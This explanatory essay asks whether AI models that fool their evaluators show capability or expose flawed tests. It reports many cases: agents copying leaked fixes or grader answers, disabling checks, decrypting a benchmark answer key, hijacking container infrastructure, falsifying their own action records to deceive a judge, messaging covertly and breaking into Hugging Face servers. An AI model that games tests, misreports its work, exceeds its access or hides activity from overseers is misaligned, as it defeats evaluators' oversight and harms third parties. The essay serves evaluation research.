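# Whether fooling an evaluator counts as evidence of capability or as a failure of the evaluation

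## What does it mean for a model to fool its evaluator?

Developers, governments and outside testers test what an AI model can do by giving it tasks and scoring the results. Sometimes a model scores well without doing the task. It may find an answer that was left accessible, trigger a bug in the scoring program, or persuade the grader to accept incorrect work. Researchers call this behaviour cheating, specification gaming or reward hacking, and they disagree about what it shows.

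*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) describes runs in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 attempted a task from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them) based on past repairs to real software. The model worked as an agent, meaning it could read files, run commands and see the results over many turns. It had to change how Ansible, an open-source tool for administering computers, picks a locale, the setting that determines a program's language and character encoding. In one run, the agent searched the project's git history, the record of every saved version of the code. The history should have stopped just before the repair, but it continued past that point. The agent found the commit (a saved set of changes) in which Ansible's developers had solved the problem, displayed it, copied the fix and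 received full credit.

The researchers then removed the fix from the history and ran Opus 4.7 on the task again. This time the agent wrote the missing function itself, tried it out and submitted it, and again received full credit.

These runs would look identical on a leaderboard. The run in which the agent wrote the function is a clean pass, because the agent did the task as its designers intended. The run in which it copied the fix is an unearned pass, because the credit does not reflect the ability the designers wanted to test. It is also an exploited pass, because the agent relied on an exploit, a way to get a higher score by using a weakness in the test.

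### From a task to a claim about ability

Every score is meant to measure some ability, called the intended capability. For SWE-bench Pro, this is the ability to repair software, and the designers choose tasks that should require it. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the related benchmark SWE-bench Verified, says that for each of the benchmark's 500 tasks, the model gets the project's code from before a real fix and the written report of the problem. The model does not see the developers' own fix, which serves as the reference solution.

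The agent then attempts the task, producing a trajectory, which is a log of its actions and what it saw in return. A grader or a judge scores the result. A grader is a program that does this automatically, for instance by running unit tests, which check that a piece of code gives the right output. A judge is a person or another language model that reads the answer and scores it. The evaluator is everyone and everything that decides the score, which includes the test's designers and their grader or judge. Someone then interprets the score as a claim, such as "this model can repair software".

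Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, write the whole arrangement as a protocol,

P = {E, I, S, V},

where E is the environment, I the information that flows to the agent, S the scoring function and V the verification, meaning the evidence that the agent earned its credit in a way that fits the claim. A score supports a claim about a capability only if the protocol keeps that capability necessary for success. In the Ansible run with the copied fix, the scoring worked, since the copied code was correct. The trouble lay in the information. The answer had reached the agent, so passing no longer required the ability to write it.

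Shao and colleagues measure the damage as a gap, G = S(exploit) − S(intended), which is the score a model gets through the shortcut minus its score on the same task without it. For the Ansible task, both scores are full marks, so G is zero. The copied fix happened not to overstate what Opus 4.7 could do there, but nobody could have known that without another run with the shortcut removed.

The same task shows the difference between capability, which is what a model can do, and propensity, which is what it tends to do. Opus 4.7 could write the fix, but it copied the answer when one was available. Propensity also changes with circumstances. METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced models, believes that the prompts around a task and the wording of its instructions can change how often a model cheats.

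### Three ways to fool an evaluator

A model can fool its evaluator by finding the answer in the test's surroundings, such as files, version histories or the open internet. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, searched its own logs for cheating and found several cases. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, an agent proves that it broke into a system by submitting a secret string called the "flag". CAISI saw OpenAI's GPT-5 download a published walkthrough of a challenge, search the text for the pattern that flags follow, and submit the match. In another Cybench task, the flag had accidentally been left in a configuration file that agents could open. Finding an answer this way can take very little work. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* shows Composer 2.5, a model from the coding-tool company Cursor,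 finding the commit that fixed a bug and applying it with one git command.

A model can fool its evaluator by exploiting a flaw in the grader. For example, a designer may want a bug fixed, but the grader checks only that the tests pass, which some code can do without fixing the bug. CAISI gave OpenAI's o4-mini a bug in which overlapping entries in the data triggered an assertion, a line that stops the program when some condition fails. The bug report suggested removing the duplicates, but the model disabled the assertion and passed. In a security test, GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a known vulnerability by sending a server one carefully formed request that would trap it in an endless loop. Instead, it sent an unending stream of random data until the server stopped responding, which was the result the grader checked for.

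A model can fool its evaluator by giving a wrong answer that convinces the judge. When no program can check the work, the judge has to go by how the answer reads. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites an extreme result by Zheng and colleagues, whose "null model" scored 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark on which a language model compares answers. The null model returns the same text whatever the question, and it got this score by exploiting the template that presents the answers to the judge. A persuasive wrong answer may leave no suspicious command in the trajectory, so catching it requires the ground truth, the correct label established independently of the judge.

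The line between surroundings and grader is not sharp. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) makes a similar division, between flawed scoring rules and environments with too few constraints, and calls the boundary fuzzy because both together specify the task. An example in METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) fits both categories, because the surroundings that the model exploited were also the grader. OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast kernel, a small program for a graphics processor. Its submission traced back through the running Python program to the correct answer, which the scoring code had already computed for comparison, and returned that. It also switched off the synchronisation that the timer relied on, so the kernel appeared to take almost no time.

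A model can fool its evaluator without intending to deceive; a null model, for example, has no intentions. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that, for some tasks, every frontier model it tested could reproduce the human fix, or details of the problem statement word for word, because they were in its training data. A model that writes out a remembered fix has not searched for anything or broken any rule. Luo and colleagues describe an agent that fetched a web page listing famous works of art and received only the beginning of it, but still stated that a work was number 17 on the list and passed. They call the pass unearned but found no evidence that the agent was trying to exploit a weakness in the grading.

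Other runs look much more deliberate. When METR asked o3 whether its plan for the kernel task matched the user's intention, it answered "no" all ten times. METR contrasts this with an older, much-cited agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented and so could not know that it was cheating.

### Whose intent counts

Organisations that test models differ on which of these runs count as cheating. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, give CAISI's definition, under which a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the task works in practice, and solves it "in a way that subverts the validity of the measurement". This depends on the evaluator's intent, regardless of whether the model broke a stated rule or knew, or ought to have known, that the evaluator would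 object. NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, reasons that an unintended solution can mean that the test is not measuring what its users think, in which case the result may not carry over to other settings. It adds that loopholes penalise models that keep to the spirit of the instructions. CAISI treats a model's readiness to go against a user's wishes as a separate problem.

In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR defines cheating by the means the model used. A model cheats if it gets a better result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows, instead of solving the task "within the expected evaluation constraints". Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly refers to shortcuts that are out of scope for the task or against its explicit rules.

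A run of o3 on SWE-bench Verified shows the difference. CAISI had left internet access open so that agents could install the software packages they needed. o3 used the connection to fetch the newest version of the library it was supposed to repair, and read how someone else had already fixed the bug. CAISI counts this as cheating, because a programmer with a fresh bug cannot look up its future repair. Under METR's wording the case is much less clear. The open connection was a deliberate choice rather than a bug, and CAISI mentions no rule against reading newer code. Only the phrase about expected constraints could bring the run in, and that leads straight back to what the evaluator expected. (In practice METR might well count it. Its 2025 post lists access to an existing implementation among the hacks it found.)

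Conversely, an attempt can count as reward hacking for METR but not as cheating under CAISI's definition. On a METR task about programming-contest problems, agents often assumed that the answers were stored somewhere in the environment and wrote code to read them, but no answers were there. METR counted these attempts as reward hacking, though it was unsure whether trying to read a nonexistent file is "actually 'cheating'". CAISI's definition excludes them because they didn't solve any problems or distort the measurement.

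CAISI's approach seems better for deciding what a score means, but it requires the evaluator to have had a definite intent. Jain points out that some tests are meant to show how well an agent uses everything around a real project, including its history and the web. On such a test, o3's lookup would be a legitimate pass. Whether the same commands count as solving or exploiting depends on which capability the designers meant to measure, and the question has no answer if they never decided.

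Blaming the model requires more evidence. Luo and colleagues confirm a "violation" only when the trajectory shows a concrete mechanism, a knowing choice to use it (unless the act is deceptive in itself), and a bearing on the grade. Even with those criteria written down, two of the researchers disagreed on some of the 39 trajectories they labelled independently. They agreed in 34 cases on whether the pass was earned, and in 31 when they also had to separate reward hacking from other unearned passes. Whenever they disagreed, the same researcher gave the harsher label.

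### The trouble with "reward hacking"

The most common name for fooling an evaluator, reward hacking, comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. In the strict sense, reward hacking occurs when a model learns something during this training that scores well but that its designers did not want. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formal definition from Skalse and colleagues, in which a reward function is hackable when optimizing it can decrease the true reward.

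Language models are also judged during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, and then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model therefore acts as a judge, and the language model can learn to exploit its mistakes. If the reward model scores answers higher just for being long, the language model learns to write long answers. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) cites experiments in which models trained on hackable rewards learned to deceive human graders.

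However, a model receives no reward during an evaluation. METR acknowledges this in a footnote but still uses "reward hacking" for any cheating on a task, as is now common. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, who note that some writers use the term only for training, call the behaviour they test "specification gaming", meaning an action that scores highly but that the model's developers or users did not intend.

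A model can exploit its reward in training without cheating on tests, and it can cheat on a test without having been rewarded for cheating. A model that has learned to pad its answers has exploited its reward, but it hasn't cheated on any task that a user set it. Another model might copy an answer during a test although no one ever rewarded it for copying, perhaps because training on sound tasks taught it to keep trying until something works. METR takes cheating on its tests as evidence that the model learned to cheat in training. That is plausible, and Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found more exploiting after reinforcement learning in all four pairs of open models they compared. But a trajectory from a test cannot alone show where the habit came from.

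### Two readings of an exploited pass

Passing a test by exploiting the grader can be read as evidence of capability. To return the grader's own answer, o3 had to work out how the scoring code ran, where the result sat in memory and how to manipulate the timer, which many programmers would find difficult. METR says that telling a clever optimization from a brittle hack often takes specialist knowledge.

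On the other reading, the pass shows that the test failed. Jain writes that the SWE-bench Pro score of Cursor's own model "mixed coding ability with access to known fixes", so evaluators cannot learn from that score whether the model can fix bugs. Those who take this view will repair the test and discard the score. Anyone who still credits the model with an ability has to say which one, because the copied Ansible run certainly did not show that the model could write the fix.

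## Why might an exploited pass say nothing about the ability being tested?

The case for treating an exploited pass as only a failure of the test depends on Shao and colleagues' condition that success must require the intended capability. If the answer is in a project's version history, a model that can repair software and one that can't will both pass, so the pass doesn't distinguish them.

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is an even chance that a model can fix a certain kind of bug. On a sound test, a model with the ability passes 90% of the time and a model without it passes 10% of the time, so a pass raises the evaluator's confidence from 50% to 90%. Now suppose a copy of the fix is easy to find and any model would use it, so both kinds of model pass 95% of the time. A pass then leaves the evaluator's confidence at 50%. It shouldn't lower it either, since a model that copies a fix may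 also be able to write it, as Opus 4.7 was.

An exploitable test can still provide some evidence of ability. If a model without the ability finds the leaked fix only half the time, a pass on the same test still raises the evaluator's confidence that the model has the ability to about 64%. The argument also depends on the exploit being about as easy for models without the ability as for models with it. That is plausible for copying a commit but much less plausible for o3's manipulation of the kernel timer.

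Psychologists and educational testers worked on this problem long before AI researchers did. They use the word "construct" for what a test is meant to measure, such as reading comprehension, and a test has construct validity to the extent that its scores reflect it. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces the idea to a 1955 paper by Cronbach and Meehl and argues for applying its formal methods to AI benchmarks. The need is greatest for abstract abilities. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) points out that models are quickly saturating narrow tasks and that researchers are turning to tests of general abilities such as "reasoning", which nobody can observe directly.

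Messick wrote in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity belongs to the meaning of the scores and not to the test itself. One threat to validity is what he called construct-irrelevant easiness, when something other than the ability being tested makes a test easier for some people. A question may contain a stray clue, or the material may already be familiar. His example is a sight-reading test in which some of the musicians have already practised the piece. They will play it well, but that doesn't show that they can sight-read.

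A model may find an answer in a leaked commit, or it may have already seen the problem in its training data. Anthropic gives an example of training data exposure in the system card (a developer's report on a new model) for Claude Opus 4.5. A question from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, asked for the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. The model's working led to 27903/32768, which would make the answer 60,671. It instead wrote 237, which is correct but did not follow from its working. Anthropic found that rephrased AIME questions and official solutions had stayed in the training data despite its efforts to remove them.

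### From exposure to a misleading score

Shao and colleagues turned this reasoning into a procedure for auditing agent benchmarks. Any part of a benchmark's protocol, from the environment to the verification, can let an agent pass without using the intended capability. A benchmark with a real code repository, a browser and repeated feedback is closer to actual work than a multiple-choice quiz, which gives a model little besides the questions. But each extra file or connection may also give the agent another way to exploit the test, so the evaluator has more to verify.

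Shao and colleagues describe the failure as a chain, Expose → Exploit → Mislead:

- **Expose:** the protocol makes something available that can raise the score without the intended capability. This might be a published answer, a readable hidden file, a pattern in how the test data were generated, feedback that gives away the target, or a flaw in the scoring.
- **Exploit:** the agent uses it.
- **Mislead:** the agent gets credit for the result, and the score overstates the intended capability.

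The auditors look for separate evidence of each step, because one can occur without the next. In one task, the agent had to write a fast program for joining two database tables. It could have read the expected number of matches and a checksum (a short code for verifying the output) and returned those values. It wrote a genuine join instead, so there was an exposure but no exploit.

A score can also mislead when the agent exploits nothing. On WildClawBench, a set of long practical tasks, an agent asked to summarise a book chapter read it but submitted nothing. The scoring program gave it full marks, even though the program's own validity check had flagged the submission as invalid.

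The gap G, the score with the shortcut minus the score without it, was zero for the Ansible task but can be much larger. One of the audit's test cases was about causal discovery, in which a program receives a table of measurements and has to work out which variables cause which. The test's data generator always listed causes before their effects. An agent's code took advantage of this by considering only earlier variables as possible causes, which removed the hardest part of the problem. The score rose from 0.018 to 0.639, so

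G = 0.639 − 0.018 = 0.621.

About 97% of the final score therefore came from the order of the columns. The code looked legitimate because causal discovery methods normally make assumptions about structure. Only someone who knew how the generator worked could have spotted the shortcut.

### What the audit found

Shao and colleagues examined 2,385 trajectories from 15 benchmarks. They report problems in 67.0% of the trajectories from FrontierScience and 66.7% of those from AutoLab, though these two figures measure different things. For the other benchmarks, the rate was at most 21.7%, and for five it was zero.

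FrontierScience, OpenAI's test of expert-level science, includes a Research track of problems that a PhD scientist might meet during a project, each needing at least three to five hours (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026). A language model scores the answers against a ten-point marking scheme, and an answer needs seven points to pass. The problems could draw on published work but had to be new, and reviewers checked them for direct overlap. Even so, Shao and colleagues found agents locating the papers behind the problems and copying the solutions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi-k2.6 made 960 attempts, of which 494 passed. Shao and colleagues flagged 331 of these as suspect, or two-thirds of the passes and about a third of all attempts.

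In *AutoLab*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) present 36 tasks in which an agent has hours to improve a working but inefficient piece of software. They took unusual care over security, and even had an adversarial agent look for shortcuts while they built the tasks. Shao and colleagues still found exposures in 24 of the 36, including one in which the agent could have read the answers to the final test. But this figure includes every task with an exposure, whether or not the agent used it, and the honestly written database join is among them. It therefore doesn't show that agents cheated on two-thirds of AutoLab.

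The lower rates are also hard to interpret. For five benchmarks, including three versions of SWE-bench, the auditors looked only at trajectories that already seemed suspicious, so those rates don't apply to the benchmarks as a whole. Four of the five sets with no problems came from internal test suites, and three of the five researchers work for the Hunyuan team at the Chinese company Tencent. Outsiders will find those results hard to check.

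Shao and colleagues had a usable comparison score, and so could calculate G, in only five cases:

| Test | Shortcut | G |
|---|---|---|
| WildClawBench, chapter summary | Full marks for an empty submission | 1.00 |
| EdgeBench, first case | A loophole in the scoring process | 0.859 |
| EdgeBench, second case | Feedback that revealed the hidden targets | 0.835 |
| Causal discovery | Variables listed in causal order | 0.621 |
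| FrontierScience, a subset of runs | Solutions copied from source papers | 0.447 |

These gaps, which the paper summarises as 0.45 to 1.00, show that a shortcut can account for most of a score. They don't show how much shortcuts inflate scores on average, because the cases were not a random sample. The causal-discovery case was a deliberate probe, and the EdgeBench figures come from the benchmark's designers, who had reported the failures themselves.

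The comparison scores also mean different things. The empty summary deserved zero, but the agent never tried to write a summary, so the score doesn't show how well it can summarise. For FrontierScience, runs that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850 and the remaining runs 0.403, a gap of 0.447. Shao and colleagues describe this as a comparison on the same tasks, but the agent may also have been more persistent in the runs where it found the paper, or those runs may have differed in other ways, so the paper may not explain the whole gap.

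### How reliable was the audit's own judge?

A language model, by default GPT-5.5, made the audit's initial decisions. It received one suspicious piece of evidence at a time, along with the rules of the task. It could read the saved files but not run anything, and it had to cite the exact events and lines behind its verdict. Further checks compared these citations with the trajectory, the submitted work and the grader's record.

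To test the judge, the researchers labelled some trajectories by hand. The judge agreed with all 21 human labels on MLS-Bench, a machine-learning benchmark, including some for runs in which an agent had opened a hidden file but not used it. It did less well on 53 FrontierScience trajectories, missing 9 of the 38 in which the agent had copied from a source and wrongly flagging 2 of the 12 genuine derivations. In the other three, the model had answered from memory, which the researchers treated as out of scope, and the judge didn't flag them. Since the judge had more misses than false alarms, the 67.0% figure is more likely to be too low than too high.

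Of the 31 trajectories that the judge flagged, 29 were copies, a precision of 0.94. The precision is this high partly because most of the sample was copied. If only 10 runs in 100 were copies, a judge with the same error rates would catch about 8 of them and wrongly flag 15 honest ones. The judge's false alarm rate must be much lower on other benchmarks, because it flagged none of the 820 trajectories in the five clean sets. The rate may be higher here because a genuine derivation of a published result is hard to distinguish from a copy.

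GPT-5.5 also produced some of the audited runs. There is no clear sign of favouritism, since 65.0% of GPT-5.5's passes were flagged as misleading against 69.7% of Kimi-k2.6's, a difference that could easily be chance. But human labels for each model separately would be a better check.

### The copied sorting network

One of the audit's clearest verdicts, and one of its most debatable, concerns an AutoLab task about sorting networks. In a sorting network, numbers travel along parallel wires, and a fixed sequence of comparators puts them in order. Each comparator compares the values on two wires and swaps them if they are out of order. A good network sorts every possible input with few comparators.

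The agent had to build a network for 16 inputs. The starting network had 80 comparators, and the reference solution, taken from the published literature, had 60. For a network with m comparators, the score is

s = (80 − m) / (80 − 60),

so 70 comparators earn half marks and 60 earn full marks. The agent submitted the published 60-comparator network and received full marks. Its trajectory contained no search of its own. Shao and colleagues took the intended capability to be searching for a small network, and therefore judged the score misleading.

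Xu and colleagues, who built the benchmark, describe both a careful search and "reproducing the literature's hand-tuned optimal layouts" as ways to beat the starting network. The run also meets their standard of validity, under which a higher score must require a better implementation, because a network with 60 comparators is better than one with 80 regardless of where it came from.

Xu and colleagues built AutoLab to measure sustained improvement over many rounds of testing and editing, and they conclude that persistence predicts success better than the quality of the first attempt does. An agent that writes out a known answer needs no persistence. Its full marks are good evidence that it can supply an excellent 16-input network, but no evidence that it could discover one or would keep improving its work for hours.

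Messick considers a test of subject knowledge that requires a lot of reading. If the score is meant to measure subject knowledge alone, it will be too low for poor readers. If it is meant to predict performance in a job that requires both reading and subject knowledge, the reading belongs in the test. Messick admits that deciding what is irrelevant is "tricky and contentious".

Recall is a useful ability because many practical problems already have published solutions. If the agent produced the network from memory, the audit's treatment of recall seems inconsistent, because the judge counted this as misleading while the researchers put the three remembered FrontierScience answers out of scope.

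A claim about discovery needs a task that recall alone cannot complete. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent asked to improve on the best published sorting network for some number of inputs between 25 and 40. The agent chose 31 inputs, for which the best published network used 180 comparators. Copying that network would only have equalled the record, so success would have required a new one.

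### When looking things up is the job

A natural objection to this argument is that looking things up is a skill that real jobs reward. Employers are usually pleased when a programmer finds an existing fix in two minutes.

Finding the relevant paper is part of what some benchmarks are meant to test. BrowseComp-Plus, which Anthropic used for Opus 4.5, tests how well an agent answers difficult questions by searching about 100,000 documents. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of complete physics research projects, grades how well agents draw together existing literature.

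Someone could read FrontierScience scores the same way. Shao and colleagues report that, with both models, an agent usually passed once it found the source paper. The score is therefore some evidence of whether an agent can find and use a relevant paper, which many scientists would like to know.

Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether models could reason through research problems, so they required the problems to be new. Scientists often need help because nobody has published the answer, and an agent that passed by copying the answer from a paper has not shown that it can help them. CAISI rejected o3's lookup of newer code for a similar reason.

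Accidental leaks are poor tests even of lookup, because nobody chose how hard the answers are to find. One may take a single command and another an hour of searching. BrowseComp-Plus gives every agent the same collection of documents, which makes differences in search ability much easier to compare. An evaluator who wants to credit lookup would do better to test it deliberately than to reinterpret passes on a test of something else.

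### Good answers that the grader rejects

Graders can also make the opposite error and mark down a good answer because nobody foresaw it. Messick calls this side of the problem construct-irrelevant difficulty. Sometimes the cause is just a flaw in the grader's instructions or the task's settings. When Anthropic changed the instructions for the model that graded BrowseComp-Plus, the model marked fewer correct answers wrong, and GPT-5's score on the same transcripts rose from 70.12% to 72.89%. In one AutoLab task, Shao and colleagues found inconsistent settings that could force a score of zero whatever the agent did.

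A harder case comes from τ²-bench, in which an agent deals with simulated customers while following a company's policies. In the airline section, a customer with a basic economy ticket wanted to change flights. The policy did not allow this, and the expected response was to refuse. Claude Opus 4.5 found that the policy did allow basic economy passengers to move to a higher cabin, where tickets could be changed. It proposed that the customer pay for an upgrade and then change the flight. In other runs it cancelled the booking and made a new one, reasoning that this was not a modification. The grader marked these solutions as failures.

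Anthropic has described the episode in several ways. Its launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, calls the upgrade an "insightful (and legitimate)" solution, but adds that getting around intended constraints could count as reward hacking in other contexts. Anthropic says in a guide to building evaluations that the model "failed" the test as written but found a better solution for the user. The system card more cautiously describes the model as exploiting loopholes against the policy's apparent intent.

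These descriptions differ because they assume the score measures different things. If it measures whether an agent can help a customer within the written rules, the grader rejected a valid solution, but if it measures whether an agent respects a policy's purpose, the failing mark was fair. This was not an exploited pass in either case, because the loophole was in the airline's policy and using it lowered the model's score.

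The failure also doesn't show that Opus 4.5 is unable to follow such a policy. When Anthropic reworded the policy to say it was meant to prevent modifications by any route, the model stopped using the loopholes. Anthropic now advises against using the airline section to compare models or measure how reliably they follow policies.

Anthropic also wrote a corrected version of the airline section and sent the changes to the benchmark's creators. Maddox and Zumbo (2026) recommend something similar in their review of unexpected responses in educational and psychological tests. They favour using these responses to understand and improve the test, as some testers do, over treating them as a threat to detect and remove.

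On the original version, Opus 4.5 scored 70.1% (a footnote gives 67.9%) and the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70%. On the corrected version, they scored 87.8% and 77.4%. If the corrections are sound, the original test did not show a difference of about ten points between the models. The loopholes cannot account for all of the change, because Anthropic also fixed other problems with the tasks and grading.

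A developer that corrects a test and then scores better on it deserves some suspicion, but there is independent evidence that these tasks needed correcting. According to Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the airline section of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, 24 of the section's 50 tasks have known faults, including wrong answer keys and contradictory policies.

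## What ability does a successful exploit show?

A model that carries out an exploit has the skills the exploit requires, even if nobody set out to test them. Opus 4.7 had to find the Ansible fix, and o3 had to find the grader's answer. An exploit can therefore be evidence of capability even when the pass is worthless as evidence of the intended capability.

A successful exploit gives a lower bound on a model's skill. If the exploit requires a certain level of skill in network troubleshooting, for example, a model that completes it has at least that level. Its true level may be much higher, since the exploit didn't require anything harder. The bound covers only the skills the exploit used, so it provides little evidence about the capability the evaluation was meant to measure unless that capability involves some of the same skills.

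Estimating r is the difficult part. An exploit that looks ingenious may have been easy for the model, because it remembered the trick, read about it or had help. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) note in *ExploitGym*, a benchmark of hacking tasks, that agents may already know about vulnerabilities in older versions of software. Using a remembered flaw takes less skill than discovering one. The evaluator should therefore base the bound on the easiest route that fits the trajectory.

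### From finding an answer to recognising the test

Most exploits establish only that a model has basic abilities. OpenAI reports that the vast majority of the cheating it sees involves finding answers on public websites or in version histories. Cheating this way shows that the model can search and recognise an answer, which does little to distinguish it from other current agents.

Exploiting a grader or its surroundings usually takes more skill, because the model has to understand a system it may never have seen before. OpenAI describes a case from training in which an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing its code. The agent could only send inputs to a hidden copy and compare the outputs. It found a security flaw in the setup, used it to reach the hidden copy and submitted the original code. The run shows that the agent could find and use a flaw in an unfamiliar system,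 but it is no evidence that the agent could work out a program from its behaviour.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 identified the test it was taking as BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 difficult questions that an agent answers by searching the web. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test*, the model began with a legitimate search, then inferred that the question might come from a benchmark. It went through candidate benchmarks, ruled out GAIA after checking 122 of its questions, and sent sub-agents to look for BrowseComp. The answers were encrypted, but the method and password were in public code. When its web tool could not read the encrypted file, the model found another copy and decrypted every answer.

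Decryption was easy because the password was public. Guessing where the question came from, eliminating alternatives and tracking down an obscure file took more skill, and BrowseComp is meant to measure similar skills. This exploit is therefore better evidence of the intended capability than a copied commit would be, but it doesn't show that the model could have answered the question without the exploit.

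A changelog entry in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 reports that an improved detection system flagged 11 unintended solutions in multi-agent runs. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those 11 questions, the model got 8 right. As with Opus 4.7 and the Ansible fix, cheating on a task didn't mean the model couldn't solve it.

The overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. If Anthropic had simply marked all 11 answers wrong, the score would have fallen to about 85.9%. The OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, describes the episode as undermining the integrity of evaluations. The effect on this score was small, but a model that has the whole answer key could in principle score 100%.

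### A broken hacking challenge in 2024

OpenAI's *o1 system card*, from September 2024, describes an early case of a model taking control of part of its test environment. OpenAI was testing a version of o1-preview that had not had its final safety training on "capture the flag" challenges, which are hacking tasks like those in Cybench. One challenge was supposed to run in a container, an isolated environment for software, but a bug in OpenAI's infrastructure stopped the container from starting.

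The model could not connect, so it scanned the network. It found that a misconfiguration had exposed the interface that controlled the containers. It briefly tried to repair the broken container, then started a new copy with a command that printed the flag, and read the flag in the logs.

OpenAI called this "benign" and typical of system administration, but also saw elements of power seeking, because the model gathered extra resources when its goal proved impossible. The run shows that the model could diagnose a fault, give up on a failed plan and use an administrator's tool to reach its goal. These skills are useful for hacking, and OpenAI noted that planning and backtracking had been bottlenecks for AI hacking. But the vulnerable software never ran, so the model did not attack it.

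o1-preview was not a strong hacker, despite its exploit in this story. The final version, which performed about as well as the one in the story, solved 43.0% of high-school challenges, none at college level and 7.3% at professional level when given 12 attempts at each challenge. Even the professional figure overstated its skill, because most of the models' solutions, OpenAI found, were shortcuts the contest organisers had not foreseen, such as a simple Python technique where they had expected an advanced one. OpenAI rated the model's cybersecurity risk as low.

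AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a similar case from 2026. AISI had accidentally made a hacking challenge impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's testing infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert and failed, although AISI believes it could have worked against a less secure system. The failed attempt is evidence of the model's propensity to try such attacks, but it doesn't show that the model could have broken in.

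### When the test is itself a test of hacking

On a hacking benchmark, fooling the evaluation can require many of the same skills the benchmark is meant to measure. ExploitGym has 898 tasks based on real vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel. The agent receives a vulnerability and an input that triggers it, and has to turn them into a working attack that retrieves a flag. A second agent then reads the trajectory to judge whether the attack used the assigned vulnerability.

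The models often captured a flag by a route other than the flaw being tested. GPT-5.5 did so for 90 of its 210 flags, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview for 69 of its 226. Wang, Schiller and colleagues call this "an important capability signal in its own right" but leave these runs out of the main score. They point out that another flaw may be easier to exploit, and that defenders often want to know how dangerous one particular flaw is.

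More often, the agent came across a more useful flaw close to the one it was studying. In rarer cases, it decided that the assigned vulnerability was unusable and searched the software for a new one. The task did not require this search, because ExploitGym supplies the vulnerability. The agent's unearned pass may therefore be better evidence of general hacking skill than a clean pass on the same task.

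These counts depend on the judges, which Wang, Schiller and colleagues compared with human labels on 58 trajectories. The GPT-5.5 judge matched all 58 labels, and the Claude Opus 4.6 judge matched 56. In both of its errors, the Claude judge accepted an attack on an unrelated flaw as an attack on the assigned one. Only the Claude judge scored the Mythos Preview runs, so the figure of 69 is more likely to be too low than too high.

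Evaluators can follow up an unexpected success by testing the skill it seems to show. In *CyberGym* (2025), researchers asked agents to reproduce known vulnerabilities, and the agents sometimes triggered different ones, including some in the latest version of the software. The researchers then had agents search 431 open-source projects, where they found 25 more vulnerabilities that had been unknown. These results are much stronger evidence that agents can discover vulnerabilities than the accidental finds were.

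### The Hugging Face incident

In the strongest example of exploits as evidence of capability, the test scores also became meaningless. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym tasks, with the usual safeguards against hacking switched off to measure the models' full ability. Some of these agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on a six-day investigation at OpenAI's offices by two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

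OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and while looking for another way, they found they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of these agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

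Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task, so a correct flag was no longer evidence that an agent had attacked anything. OpenAI's version of the test had no judge reading the trajectories, so Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents could have earned perfect scores by submitting the flags they already had.

The agents did not know this. They had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a judge to check how they had obtained their flags. They spent days looking for ways to deceive the judge, including by tampering with the records of their own actions. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contain falsified records, though all the cases the investigators found were small experiments.

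The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. An agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shared them, and about 700 agents eventually took part. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level control of a connected group of machines.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mainly wanted to know how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' trajectories. The scorer was the main motive for about 60, and solutions or trajectories for about 30. OpenAI describes the agents as trying to find solutions online. The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because most agents had both motives. The investigators' figures are also uncertain,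 because they come from AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues had no time to check the classifications in detail.

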